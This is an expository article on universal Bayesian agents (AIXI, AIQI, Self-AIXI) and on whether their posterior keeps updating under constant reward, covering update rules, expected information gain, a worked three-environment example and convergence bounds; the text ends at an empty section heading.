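# Does a Bayesian agent keep learning about its environment when its reward is constant?

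## Universal Bayesian agents and the reward signal

Universal artificial intelligence is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent starts in an unknown environment and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced the field's central model, AIXI, in his 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines sequential decision theory, which prescribes how to act when the probabilities of events are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction, which prescribes what to predict when they are unknown. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment, revises those probabilities after each step, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

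Reward has two roles in this scheme. The agent maximises it and also uses it as evidence, since every hypothesis about the environment includes a prediction of the reward. A constant reward does not generally freeze the agent's beliefs. The agent still applies Bayes' rule at every step, and whether its beliefs then change, and whether they come closer to the truth, depends on what else it perceives, what it does, and what exactly "constant reward" means.

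### The loop and its notation

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the general form of the loop in which AIXI and related agents interact with their environment. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Leike's example is a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The agent keeps its full history, the sequence of all actions and percepts so far (a₁e₁a₂e₂…), because in general no shorter summary contains everything relevant to the future.

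Long stretches of constant reward are ordinary in this model. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the environment provides nonzero reward "from time to time", and the agent has to make sense of whatever comes in between.

A toy example shows the remaining notation. A robot stands in a room with a switch and a lamp. At each step it presses the switch or waits, sees whether the lamp lights, and receives a reward of 0. A policy, π, is a rule that picks the action from the history, such as "always press". An environment, ν, is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the agent's action. Suppose the robot considers two environments, A and B, and pressing the switch lights the lamp with probability 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B. The hypothesis class, M, is the set of environments under consideration, here just A and B. The theory assumes that the true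 environment, μ, is in M. The prior, w(ν), is the probability the agent gives each environment at the start, say one half each.

The mixture, ξ, is the average of the environments' predictions, weighted by the agent's current probabilities:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e), summed over all ν in M.

Before the first press, the mixture probability that the lamp will light is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Once the percept arrives, the agent replaces each weight by a new one, in an update that Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write in a single line:

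w(ν) ← w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e).

The new weights are the posterior. If the lamp lights, the weight of A rises from 0.5 to 0.64 and the weight of B falls to 0.36. After three presses that all light the lamp, the weight of A is 0.85. Both hypotheses predicted the constant reward of 0, so it cancelled out of the calculation. The update rule uses the whole percept and doesn't treat reward separately. In a class of deterministic environments, a single wrong prediction about either the observation or the reward rules out a hypothesis.

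### Value, and the definition of AIXI

So far the robot has beliefs and no reason to do anything. The reason comes from the value of a policy, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from following it. With the most common kind of discounting, as Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it, the value V is the expectation of

(1 − γ) · (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1, so an agent that receives a reward of 0.5 for ever has a value of exactly 0.5. In the room with the lamp every policy has value 0.

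A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest value under the mixture. It looks ahead through the possible futures, taking the best option wherever it has a choice of action and the ξ-weighted average wherever a percept is due. AIXI is the agent that results when M contains all computable environments and the prior favours simple ones:

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the two halves of this recipe to Epicurus, who taught that one should discard no hypothesis consistent with the facts, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest. (Strictly, the class is a little wider and includes environments whose probabilities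 a program can only approximate from below. Usage also varies: Kim and Lee give the name AIXI to the Bayes-optimal policy over any countable class, while Aslanides and colleagues write AIξ for the general agent and keep AIXI for the universal one.)

Equivalently, the agent can be described as running every program for some universal computer, with its actions as input, and keeping those whose output matches the percepts so far. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the minus its length. The agent learns by eliminating programs, and it eliminates a program as soon as any part of any percept contradicts that program's output. A program that correctly predicts a constant reward is therefore still eliminated if it gets the camera image wrong.

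These hypotheses cover the task as well as the surroundings. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe each one as a combination of a reward function and dynamics, meaning how the world changes and how the agent perceives it. They call the posterior mixture AIXI's "world model", and they stress that no computer can run AIXI. Because AIXI is a mathematical limit, claims about what happens to its beliefs under a constant reward mostly have to be proved.

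### Learning and acting

Leike equates intelligence with learning plus acting. Learning means arriving at accurate beliefs about the future, and acting means choosing actions in pursuit of a goal, such as reward or understanding the environment. Learning in this sense only takes in data, and Leike adds that it "does not require a goal".

The pseudocode that Aslanides and colleagues give for a family of Bayesian agents separates learning from reward maximisation. The procedure takes any policy as input, draws an action from it, receives the percept, and multiplies every weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). Reward maximisation happens earlier, when the policy is computed, and plays no part in revising the weights. In the formula for AIXI, the revision is not a separate step. Leike points out that maximising expected reward under the posterior is the same as maximising it under the prior, conditional on the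 history. Conditioning on the history includes the updating, so a constant reward does not stop it.

Separating AIXI's learning from its acting also helps in reading the literature, because praise and criticism of AIXI often concern different parts of it. Google DeepMind's textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AIXI as "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Leike rejects that status because an unlucky prior can make the agent behave very badly. This objection concerns how AIXI acts, and Leike still regards Solomonoff's induction as a complete theoretical solution to learning, given unlimited computation.

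The parts affect each other because actions determine which percepts arrive. If the robot in the room always waits, it never sees how the lamp responds to the switch, and the probabilities of A and B stay at one half each. When Hutter argues in the 2003 paper that the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones, the actions are "pure spectators". Hutter notes that they begin to matter once the question is how much reward the agent collects. A constant reward can therefore leave the updating rule unchanged but still deprive the agent of data, if it gives the agent no reason to press the switch.

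### Why reinforcement learning suggests otherwise

Anyone who knows reinforcement learning from its practical algorithms has good grounds for expecting a flat reward to end all learning. Kim and Lee observe that the dominant methods are model-free: they learn a policy, or the values of actions, directly from experience, and never build an explicit model of the environment. Q-learning is the classic example. It stores one number for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward to come. After every step it shifts the number for the action just taken by a fraction of the error

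r + γ · (highest estimate in the new state) − (old estimate).

If all the numbers start at 0 and the reward is always 0, the error is 0 at every step and the table never changes, even if the agent visits every room in the building. If the reward is always 1, the numbers change at first, but they rise towards the same limit, 1/(1 − γ), for every action in every state, so the table ends up with no information about which door leads where. The reward is the only outside signal that can change such a learner's estimates, so the learner has nothing to store about its environment when the reward is constant.

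Kim and Lee's universal agent AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) also holds a posterior, so Bayes' rule does not fully explain the difference between it and AIXI. AIQI's hypotheses are about returns. Each one predicts the discounted sum of the next H rewards, rounded down to a grid, given the history and the next action. If the reward is constant, so is this sum. The posterior shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict that value, and once all the remaining ones predict it with certainty, no observation of a lamp or camera image can change their relative weights. AIQI uses observations only as context for predicting reward, whereas AIXI has to predict the observations themselves and can therefore learn from its mistakes about them.

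The contrast between AIXI and Q-learning disappears when the agent perceives nothing except its reward. In a multi-armed bandit, for example, the agent chooses among slot machines and perceives only the payout. If every hypothesis predicts the payout correctly, AIXI has as little to learn as Q-learning.

### What "constant" and "keeps updating" can mean

A reward can be constant in three different senses. It is a known constant when every hypothesis the agent entertains predicts the same fixed reward, as in the room with the lamp. In a thought experiment from Hutter's 2003 paper, an agent reaches this condition after starting in one of two possible environments. In one environment, taking action 1 at the first step leads to heaven (a reward of 1 forever) and taking action 0 leads to hell (a reward of 0 forever). In the other, the outcomes are reversed. The agent perceives only its reward.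 It learns from its first reward which environment it is in. From then on the reward is a known constant, and the agent stops learning because it has no uncertainty left.

The reward may instead have been constant only so far, with some hypotheses allowing it to change later. AIXI is always in this position, because for any finite history there is a program that reproduces it exactly and then changes the reward, and AIXI's prior gives every such program some weight. Only an agent with a narrower hypothesis class, or one whose reward channel can carry just a single value, can be certain that its reward is constant. While a change remains possible, an unchanged reward is itself informative. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that the reward is always 0 and another predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 at each step. Ten zeros in a row cut the odds on the second to about a third of what they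 were.

Finally, reward may be absent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to agents that maximise a utility function defined on the whole history, in which case one can "do away with rewards completely" and let environments produce only observations. The utility function must satisfy a form of continuity, or there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and zero if it never does. It should act eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step. This problem affects only the choice of actions. The agent can still update its posterior, because any policy produces a history to condition on.

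"Keeps updating" is also ambiguous. In the weakest sense, it means that the agent continues to apply Bayes' rule, which it always does as long as the mixture gives the percept a probability above zero, since the rule divides by that probability. A positive prior on the true environment ensures this. In a stronger sense, it means that the agent's probabilities change, which happens when surviving hypotheses assign different probabilities to the percept that arrives. If the reward is known to be constant, or there is none, these hypotheses must differ on the observations, but if the reward has only been constant so far, they can also differ on the reward.

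In the strongest sense, learning means that the agent's probabilities approach the truth, and neither applying Bayes' rule nor changing its probabilities guarantees this. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent comes to estimate correctly the value of the policy it is following, but the result does not extend to actions it never takes. With a bad prior, the agent can therefore keep false beliefs about those actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-known case, the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent firmly believes that it will receive a reward of 0 forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent follows that policy as long as it earns some reward. It applies Bayes' rule at every step and may learn a great deal about the world while following the policy, but it never tests its belief about what would happen if it departed from it.

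## How the posterior changes when the reward does not

Bayes' rule takes in a percept as a whole, but the calculation splits into a step for the observation and a step for the reward. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, describes the loop in that order. The environment produces an observation, given the history and the action, and then a reward, given the observation as well. So the probability that a hypothesis ν assigns to the percept is ν(o) · ν(r | o), where both factors also depend on the history and the action. Put into the update rule, this gives

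w(ν) ← w(ν) · [ν(o) / ξ(o)] · [ν(r | o) / ξ(r | o)].

To update a hypothesis's weight, the agent multiplies it by the probability the hypothesis assigned to the observation and the probability it assigned to the reward, each divided by the mixture's probability for the same event. For the reward, the mixture uses the weights already updated on the observation. The denominators are the same for every hypothesis, so the ratio between two weights changes only according to the probabilities those two hypotheses assigned.

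### When the reward factor drops out

If the reward is a known constant, every hypothesis gives it probability 1, so the mixture does too, and the second bracket is 1/1. Only the observations then change the posterior, and they change it exactly as they would for an agent with no reward channel.

The bracket equals 1 because every hypothesis gives the reward the same probability, which can also happen when the reward varies. If the reward is a fair coin flip under every hypothesis, independent of everything else, each gives it probability 0.5 and the bracket is 0.5/0.5. The bracket is also 1 if the reward is a known function of the observation, such as one point whenever the lamp is lit. In both cases the agent learns nothing from the reward beyond what it has already learned from the observation.

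If the reward has only been constant so far, the reward factor can still shift weight away from hypotheses that gave some probability to a change by now. If a hypothesis gives a change probability p at each step, each step without a change multiplies its weight by 1 − p relative to a hypothesis on which the reward never changes. Its relative weight halves after one step at p = 0.5, after about 69 steps at p = 0.01, and after about 693 at p = 0.001. But a hypothesis on which the reward stays at 0 until step 1,000 and then jumps loses no relative weight before step 1,000, because until then it makes the same predictions as a hypothesis of permanent zeros.

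How much the agent learns from a given reward can also depend on the observation that comes with it. Suppose one hypothesis is that the reward is 1 whenever the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise. It predicts a reward of 0 when the lamp is dark, but the same reward would refute it if the lamp were lit. A long run of zeros while the lamp is dark is therefore compatible with a strong link between light and reward.

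### Expected information gain

Aslanides and colleagues define the information gain of a percept as the drop in the entropy of the posterior, that is, in the agent's uncertainty about which environment is true. Before the percept arrives, the agent can compute the gain it expects. This equals the average distance between each hypothesis's predictions and the mixture's, weighted by the agent's probabilities, where distance means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. That quantity is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It obeys a chain rule, so the expected gain splits in the same way as the update:

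E[gain] = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν(o) ‖ ξ(o)) + Σ ξ(o) · Σ w(ν | o) · KL(ν(r | o) ‖ ξ(r | o)).

The first term is what the agent expects to learn from the observation. The second is what it expects to learn from the reward after seeing the observation, averaged over the observations it might see. If the reward is a known constant, the second term is zero and the first is unchanged. If the reward has only been constant so far, the second term stays above zero as long as some surviving hypothesis gives the next reward a different probability from the others.

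Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both terms are zero. This requires every hypothesis that still has positive probability to make the same prediction about the next percept. The posterior then stays the same whatever percept arrives. The agent may still be quite unsure which environment it is in. Its hypotheses may disagree about later percepts, or about an action it is not taking, but the next percept cannot help it choose between them.

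### A worked example

Three environments, A, B and C, illustrate the calculation. Each offers only one action, so the agent's policy makes no difference. The observation is either 0 or 1. It is 1 with probability 0.8 in A and C and 0.3 in B. The reward is always 0 in A and B, while in C it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of the observation. The agent's prior gives each environment a probability of one third.

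Before the first percept, the agent expects to learn more from the reward (0.30 bits) than from the observation (0.17 bits), although the reward turns out never to change.

The observations are then 1, 1, 0, 1, and every reward is 0. The table shows the agent's posterior after each step next to the posterior of an agent that sees the same observations but no rewards.

| Step | Observation | A | B | C | A, no reward | B, no reward | C, no reward |
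|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The last row comes from multiplying each environment's probabilities for the four percepts. For A the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024. For B it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0189. C has the same observation probabilities as A, but it gives each of the four zero rewards a probability of one half, so its product is 0.1024 / 16 = 0.0064. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1277, gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

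On a logarithmic scale the evidence adds up, so the contributions of the observations and the rewards can be separated. The observations do not distinguish A from C, and each zero reward adds exactly one bit in favour of A, so the odds end at 16 to 1. The rewards do not distinguish A from B. Each observation of 1 adds about 1.4 bits for A and the single 0 takes away 1.8, which leaves the odds at 5.4 to 1. The observations alone would rank C above B by 5.4 to 1, but the four zero rewards favour B by 16 to 1, so B finishes ahead by about 3 to 1.

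At the third step the agent becomes less certain. Observing 0 makes B more probable again, which raises the entropy of the posterior from 1.12 to 1.24 bits. The expected gain is never negative, but the gain from a particular percept can be, even when the agent updates correctly.

If we remove C from the example, the reward is a known constant, and the probabilities of A and B end at 0.84 and 0.16 whether or not the agent looks at its rewards. If we instead remove B and the reward channel, nothing the agent perceives can distinguish A from C, so each stays at one half forever. Restoring the rewards makes them the only evidence that separates A from C, much as the reward is the only clue to a hidden location in some simulated gridworlds.

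If the original run continues with zeros, the odds of C against A keep halving, and after ten steps they are about 1 to 1,000. From then on, the agent knows for practical purposes that the reward is constant, though it is never certain, and nearly all further learning is about A and B. But a single reward of 1 would refute both A and B and leave C with probability 1.

### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

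The history contains both actions and percepts. So far the actions have appeared only as conditions, because an environment defines the probabilities of percepts given the actions, but not the probabilities of the actions themselves. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) also require that actions not affect earlier percepts.

Calculating the posterior from the probability of the whole history gives the same result. That probability is the product of the probabilities with which the policy picked the actions and the probabilities with which the environment responded to them. The policy's part is the same for every environment, so it cancels, just like a reward that has the same probability in every environment. In the room with the lamp, the robot learns nothing about how well the switch works from the act of pressing it, but the press determines which prediction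 the next percept will test.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. Someone builds a probabilistic model from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model works perfectly for watching the expert, because the expert reaches for box 1 only when the prize is there.

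Now an agent uses the same model to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it concludes that the prize is certainly in box 1. It would have been equally certain about box 2 had it picked that one, though the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." The agent avoids it by treating its action as an intervention, set from outside the model. This removes the probability of the action given the arrangement of the boxes from the formula for the posterior, but keeps the factor for what the agent finds in the box.

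They also point out that reinforcement learning normally avoids the mistake without deliberate effort, because its practitioners treat actions as labels that select a probability distribution and don't assign probabilities to the actions themselves. AIXI avoids it for the same reason. The problem can arise in systems trained to predict actions and observations in one stream, such as a language model that continues a record of someone else's decisions. It is milder when the observations reveal what the expert knew. For example, if the agent can see into the boxes, conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

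### Agents whose actions do count

Some universal agents deliberately drop this separation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents whose hypotheses are "universes", each of which contains the agent as well as its surroundings and so predicts its actions too. After acting, the agent multiplies each universe's weight by the probability that universe assigned to the action, divided by the probability the mixture assigned to it. It updates again in the usual way when the percept arrives. Suppose two universes start with equal weight, and the agent presses the switch with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. If it presses the switch, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 before any percept arrives. The posterior can therefore change even when the reward is constant and the observation is perfectly predictable.

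By the standard of the prize and the frog, this looks like the self-delusion again, but it can be defended on the grounds that agents may really resemble each other. If two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, then a copy's own decision is good evidence about what the other will do. The disagreement is about whether the action and the environment are really linked. In the prize example, the choice of box was linked to the place of the prize only through the expert's knowledge, so the link disappears when an ignorant agent chooses. The shared program still links the two copies' decisions when one of them deliberates. According to the same paper, the agent could instead choose the causal alternative, which revises beliefs only on percepts and ignores the resemblance.

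Counting actions as evidence can also stop an agent from learning a simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study "joint AIXI", which models actions and percepts together with a single universal distribution, so each action shifts weight toward the hypotheses that favoured it. In one environment they consider, there are no observations and the reward copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1. AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the actions are, but joint AIXI's mixture never settles on the right prediction for some action sequences. Those sequences are adversarial and uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter say that joint AIXI's own policy may never produce one. They also show that rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments. Whether this works in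 stochastic environments is an open problem.

Self-AIXI updates on its actions too, but keeps the results apart. To replace AIXI's search through possible futures with learning, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), give the agent a second posterior, over policies it might be following. Its update has the same form as the one for environments, with actions in place of percepts:

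ω(π) ← ω(π) · π(a) / ζ(a),

where ζ is the mixture of all the policies, weighted by ω. At each step the agent asks how much reward each available action would bring if it behaved afterwards as ζ predicts, and takes the best one. This action enters the history, ζ learns from it, and the agent comes to anticipate its own improvements.

With a constant reward, Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about the environment just as AIXI does. It also keeps updating its beliefs about its own policy, though it may have little to learn there. If the reward is a known constant, all actions have the same value, so what the agent does depends entirely on how it breaks ties. If it always takes the first action on the list, the policy posterior shifts towards policies that do the same. As Wyeth and Hutter observe, Self-AIXI assumes that agent and environment are independent. The joint prior for a policy and an environment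 is therefore the product of their separate priors, and evidence about the policy does not change beliefs about the environment, or the reverse.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under some assumptions. One is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which they did not show for any particular class. Another is a technical condition on Self-AIXI's behaviour, which they conjectured but did not prove. Kim and Lee later removed the technical condition by making the agent occasionally take a random action, but their result holds only up to a small margin. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

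### What AIQI has left to learn

AIQI, the model-free agent, weighs predictors of the return (the discounted sum of the next H rewards) and uses observations only as context. In Kim and Lee's construction, a constant reward leaves it little to learn.

The return from an action is unknown until H more rewards have come in. AIQI therefore runs N separate mixtures, with N at least H. Each mixture handles every Nth step, so the earlier returns it needs are complete by its next forecast. When a return z is complete, the agent multiplies the weight of each predictor φ by φ(z)/ψ(z), where ψ is the mixture's forecast. Kim and Lee's implementation represents the entire history in bits but updates its weights only on the bits that encode a return.

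In the three-environment example, an AIQI that looks a single reward ahead (H = 1, with a grid fine enough to tell a reward of 0 from a reward of 1) could not distinguish A from B, because both amount to the forecast "the return is always 0". That forecast starts with a weight of two thirds, and after four rewards of 0 its weight is 0.97, against 0.03 for C. By then, AIXI has also learned that A is over five times as likely as B, using observations that AIQI recorded but did not score predictions of.

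AIQI still learns a fact about its environment, namely that the actions and patterns of observations it has encountered so far do not change its reward.

Rounding makes the problem slightly worse because it hides small changes in reward from AIQI. With H = 4, a grid of ninths (which Kim and Lee use in their rock-paper-scissors experiment) and an illustrative discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 0.344, which AIQI rounds down to 3/9. Any sequence of rewards between 0.98 and 1 gives a return that rounds to the same value, so AIQI treats the reward as constant even when it varies within that range. AIXI would see every fluctuation.

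This narrowness is consistent with Kim and Lee's main theorem, that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable. Under a constant reward, every policy earns the best achievable reward, so the guarantee holds from the first step even for an agent that knows nothing. Kim and Lee conclude that asymptotic optimality does not require an explicit world model, and a constant reward is the extreme case.

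The narrow target can help when rewards vary. In three small games, including a simplified poker and a four-by-four grid, Kim and Lee's implementation collected more reward than an approximation of AIXI in the same computing time, mainly because their implementation does no planning. They add that the AIXI approximation can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation.

### Replacing rewards by single bits

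If the posterior depends on what hypotheses predict about the reward, the values the reward can take might matter a great deal. Catt examines the extreme case where every reward becomes 0 or 1. In the main construction, a reward r between 0 and 1 becomes 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, which keeps the average reward the same.

Applying this to a constant reward leaves constants of 0 and 1 unchanged but turns a constant 0.5 into a fair coin. If the 0.5 was a known constant, every hypothesis now predicts the fair coin, so the reward factor still cancels. The agent therefore learns nothing from the random reward, just as it learned nothing from the constant one.

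If the reward has been constant so far but is not guaranteed to stay constant, the agent can lose information. For example, one hypothesis might predict a reward of 0.5 every time, while another predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the original setting, a single reward of 0.5 refutes the second hypothesis. After the conversion, both predict a fair coin flip, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Catt's construction merges such hypotheses and gives the result the sum of their prior weights.

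The effect of converting rewards to single bits on a policy's value depends on what past rewards reveal. Catt proves that no such conversion preserves values exactly in all environments. In the counterexample, the first reward is 0, ½ or 1, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 at each step with probability 1, ⅔ or ⅓ respectively. Two of the three first rewards must become the same bit, so the agent can no longer tell their futures apart. Exact preservation is possible when neither the environment's later behaviour nor the policy depends on past rewards. This includes Markov decision processes, in which the current observation contains everything relevant to the future, and partially observable ones, in which a hidden state does. For these, Catt uses a different formula for the probability of a 1, which takes later rewards into account.

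Sending each reward as a string of bits, one per time step, keeps more of the information, but an agent that adds up the bits prefers 011 to 100, even though 100 is the larger binary number. Catt fixes this by changing the discount so that each bit has half the weight of the one before. The proof that values are preserved also assumes that the policy ignores the actions it took while the bits were arriving. Catt calls this assumption strong and found it difficult to relax.

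Catt shows that the converted mixture still dominates every environment in the converted class, meaning that it gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true environment gives it. Convergence proofs require this property, and Catt concludes from it that an agent with binary rewards learns as well as one with any other set of rewards. This conclusion concerns predictions of the converted percepts in the limit. It does not guarantee that the agent can still distinguish every pair of environments that it could tell apart before.

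## What the convergence theorems promise, and where learning ends

Dominance, which Catt establishes for the converted mixture, guarantees that a Bayesian agent learns. If the prior gives the true environment μ any positive weight, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions of the next percept approach the true probabilities along the history that the agent actually produces. The result goes back to Solomonoff. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) states it for any countable class of hypotheses, without assuming that percepts are independent or that the environment's behaviour is stable over time.

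### A fixed budget for error

The proof needs little more than the update rule. At each step the agent multiplies the weight of μ by μ(e)/ξ(e), so after t steps the weight is

w(μ) · μ(e₁…eₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ),

where both probabilities are conditional on the actions. No weight can exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/w(μ). Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a sum with one term per step:

log [μ(e₁)/ξ(e₁)] + … + log [μ(eₜ)/ξ(eₜ)] ≤ log [1/w(μ)],

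where each probability is now conditional on the history so far. Averaged over the percepts that μ can produce, the term for step k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's predictions. Therefore

E[Σ KL(μ(eₖ) ‖ ξ(eₖ))] ≤ log [1/w(μ)],

however long the agent runs. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives the same bound line by line for a sequence without actions. Adding actions changes nothing, because the policy's probabilities cancel, as they do in the posterior.

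If the true environment μ has a prior weight of 1/1024, the expected total error is at most 10 bits. Giving heads a probability of 0.68 when the coin is fair is an error of about 0.1 bits. On average, the agent can make errors larger than 0.1 bits at no more than 100 steps over its lifetime. The bound doesn't restrict when those steps occur. If a rival hypothesis makes the same predictions as μ for a million steps and then different ones, the agent may make its largest error at step 1,000,001.

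A small average error still allows a few runs with very large errors, but Hutter also bounds the probability of such runs. His bound uses the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of error that never exceeds the divergence in nats. The probability that the total squared distance exceeds ln[1/w(μ)] by 10 or more is below 1%. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) adds a comparable bound for the divergence itself.

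The reward enters the proof only as part of the percept eₖ, and no step uses its numerical value. If the reward is a known constant, the whole bound applies to the agent's predictions of its observations. If the reward has only been constant so far, the bound covers errors about observations and rewards together, so neither total can exceed it.

### Merging of opinions

The bound concerns one percept at a time. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result about two observers who start with different probabilities and watch the same sequence. The observers' probabilities for the entire future converge if they "agree on what events are possible" (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). The technical condition, called absolute continuity, is that any event to which the learner gives probability 0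 must also have probability 0 under the true distribution. Leike shows that a mixture that gives μ positive weight meets this condition because it dominates μ.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains the proof using the ratio of the probabilities that the two observers gave to the history so far. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a positive, finite value. Once it has nearly converged, later percepts can barely change it, so the observers must be giving those percepts nearly the same probabilities.

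The theorem covers claims that no finite history can prove. Leike's example is the claim that all ravens are black. If the true environment never produces a raven of another colour, the mixture's probability for the claim approaches 1. Likewise, if the reward is always 0 in the history the agent produces, the agent's probability that it will always be 0 approaches 1.

Convergence need not be steady. Leike notes that seeing a black raven can sometimes lower the probability that all ravens are black, and something similar can happen with rewards. Suppose the lamp goes out while the reward stays at 0, and the main hypothesis that predicted the dark lamp also predicts that the reward will change next week. The agent is then less confident that the zeros will continue, even though it has just received another one.

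Agreement about the distant future takes longer than agreement about the next percept. In a simulation by QuantEcon, two observers watch flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. One initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and the other gives it 0.89. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by about 0.01, but their largest disagreement about any event in the infinite future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

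The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover this run, because each observer spreads the prior over a continuum of possible biases and so gives no single bias, including 0.65, positive weight. The observers still converge, but by a different theorem. For such continuous classes, Hutter shows that the bound on total error grows with the logarithm of the number of steps instead of staying constant. Each doubling of the history adds about half a bit to the bound for every unknown parameter.

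### How many wrong guesses

If the sequence is deterministic and the agent always guesses the symbol it considers most likely, it can make only a limited number of mistakes. Whenever a guess is wrong, the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the true sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, this probability can never fall below the true environment's prior weight. With a weight of 1/1024, the agent can make at most ten wrong guesses.

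Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence a weight of at least 2 to the minus the length of any program that computes it. Leike states the resulting limit on prediction errors as about 1.4 times the program's length in bits, so a predictor using this prior makes at most about 1,400 errors in total on a sequence computed by a 1,000-bit program. The factor of 1.4 comes from a general bound that also covers noisy sequences. The halving argument lowers the limit to 1,000 errors.

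If anything, a constant reward helps keep the limit low, because a program that produces the observations needs only a few more bits to print a reward of 0 beside each one. A complicated reward rule could make the program much longer and the limit much higher.

In a noisy environment even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes, so a learner is better judged by how many more it makes. If the informed predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes E plus a term of order √E, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). Leike's thesis gives a tighter bound when the true probabilities stay away from one half. In the worked example, the reward is a known constant, and the observation is 1 with probability 0.8 in environment A and 0.3 in environment B. If A is the true environment and the agent starts undecided,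 it makes on average at most 2.3 more wrong guesses than a predictor that knew this from the start.

These limits have two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer alters the limit only by a constant, but that constant can be very large. Second, an agent can make few wrong guesses and still become certain slowly. Leike shows that the mixture's remaining doubt about the next symbol shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. An agent with a constant reward may have stopped guessing long ago that the reward will change, while the small probability it gives to a change keeps falling extremely slowly.

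### Updates that no longer change much

The derivation also shows how much of the budget the agent has used. The sum of log ratios up to step t is the logarithm of the factor by which the weight of μ has grown. In the three-environment example, A's weight rose from 0.33 to 0.80 after four percepts, so if A is the true environment, the agent has used 1.27 of its 1.58 bits. The theorem applies again at any point with the posterior as the new prior, so the expected remaining error is at most log(1/0.80), or 0.32 bits.

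The agent's beliefs can therefore settle even though it keeps updating them. Leike points out that the posterior weights converge with probability 1. After 100 observations in environment A, the odds against B are typically around 2⁷⁷ to 1. The next observation still multiplies the odds on B by 0.375 or 3.5, as the first one did, but it changes the probability of A by less than a billionth of a billionth. Beliefs settle this way whether rewards vary or stay constant.

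### If the truth is outside the class

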